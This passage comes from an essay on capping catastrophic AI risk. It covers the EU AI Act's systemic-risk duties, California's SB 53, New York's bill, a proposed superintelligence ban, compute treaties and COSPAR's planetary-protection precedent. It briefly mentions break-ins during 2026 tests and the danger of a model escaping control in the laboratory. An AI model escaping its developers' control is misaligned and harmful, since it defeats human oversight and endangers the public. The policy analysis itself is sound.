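The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a risk limit than any American law in force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", whether or not any harm has occurred. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it defines its own tiers of risk, explains which risks it considers acceptable, and agrees to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Signatories must therefore have a risk limit, but each chooses its own level. This may explain why OpenAI's framework for European law gives no numerical limit.

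Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market. It can use both powers before a disaster, but whether it can use them before a model's release is disputed. The break-ins during tests in 2026 made the question urgent. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue this exempts such tests. But the Act's duties for the most capable models expressly cover risks that stem from their development, and the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether a test that reaches the real world by mistake counts as testing in those conditions.

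The dispute matters for catastrophic risk because an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. The FAA can wait until a manufacturer wants to put an aircraft into service, since an aircraft that has never flown endangers nobody. But an AI limit that began only at release would not cover the danger of losing control of a model in the laboratory.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. It can't object that the framework allows too much risk, so a developer can lower its chance of a fine by promising less.

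New York's legislators went further in June 2025, passing a bill that barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill would have set a true risk limit and left the courts to decide what was unreasonable. The governor signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Such a ban avoids the need to estimate probabilities by treating a whole class of systems as too dangerous, but defining that class is difficult. The magazine *Reason* contends that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The ban would also apply to a system that somebody could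 show to be safe, unless Congress changed the law.

None of these rules requires anyone to add up the risks from different developers. Ten companies could each meet the European standard with a level of risk that it considered acceptable, and no official would have to check whether the combined risk was acceptable.

### Inspection and actors who stay outside

A national law can't cap the world's total risk, so some proposals call for an international agreement to limit computing power, which officials can measure more easily than risk. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025 would ban the largest training runs and have inspectors track large collections of AI chips. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models, so the parties would have to keep lowering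 it.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which underlies COSPAR's policy, makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private firms, which it must authorise and supervise. This is a useful precedent for AI, because a similar agreement would make governments answerable for their developers, and countries would then have to negotiate only with one another. But COSPAR's own limits are voluntary, and a country that stands to gain from breaking a voluntary limit on AI has far more at stake than one that skimps on cleaning a spacecraft.

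The space race also produced an early version of the argument that restraint is pointless while a rival is careless. Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967), in *Planetary Contamination II*, pointed out that American precautions could not reduce the chance that Mars was contaminated below the level Soviet spacecraft had already set. They proposed that the United States keep the risk from its own missions to some fraction of the Soviet risk, and press the Soviets for details of how they sterilised their spacecraft. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, in *Contamination of Mars*, replied to this paper and a related one, and took both to be calls to abandon COSPAR's standards. COSPAR kept a numerical limit, and two years later it adopted the shared total.

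With only two actors, the proposal is fairly reasonable. If the Soviet Union ran a 10% risk and the United States a tenth of that, the total would be 10.9%, and very expensive precautions could have removed only 0.9 points of it. The proposal works much less well when many actors follow it. If one country stays outside an AI agreement and runs a 2% risk each year, while the 99 members keep to their allowances of 0.01%, the total is about 3%. If each member allows itself a tenth of the outsider's risk, the total is nearly 20%, and the members have caused most of it.

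An agreement can be worth keeping even if some actors never join. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards, but the countries that had done most of this testing stopped. The same approach would fail if one outsider created most of the risk. Members would then have to persuade it, pay it or deny it the chips it needed, and some might consider force, which is also risky.

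Inspection has to be fast as well as accurate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could end up racing to disaster if they learned too slowly that a rival had stopped. Inspectors might notice a new data centre months before it opens, but they would find it much harder to notice that a developer had copied a dangerous model onto computers it already owned, or had found a way to make an old model more capable.

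### Protecting newcomers

Safety rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. In aviation, a firm that wants to modify an existing aircraft has to show that the changed parts are safe, but the original manufacturer may refuse to share its proprietary data. The FAA notes that the firm might then have to produce that part of the safety assessment itself. COSPAR's new rules exempt missions that are under way or in an advanced stage of development. A similar exemption for existing AI models would let today's leaders keep products that a later entrant couldn't legally build.

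California reduces the burden on small firms by applying its most extensive duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold makes sense for paperwork, but it would be a mistake in a risk limit, because a small firm's project can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

Under a risk budget, it would be better to hold every actor to the same standard and make that standard cheaper to meet. A public body could assess the safety of models for free for firms below a certain size. Permits could expire each year so that nobody could buy up the budget and keep rivals out permanently. Governments could also require leading developers to share their safety methods, which would help newcomers meet the limit without giving them a more powerful model.
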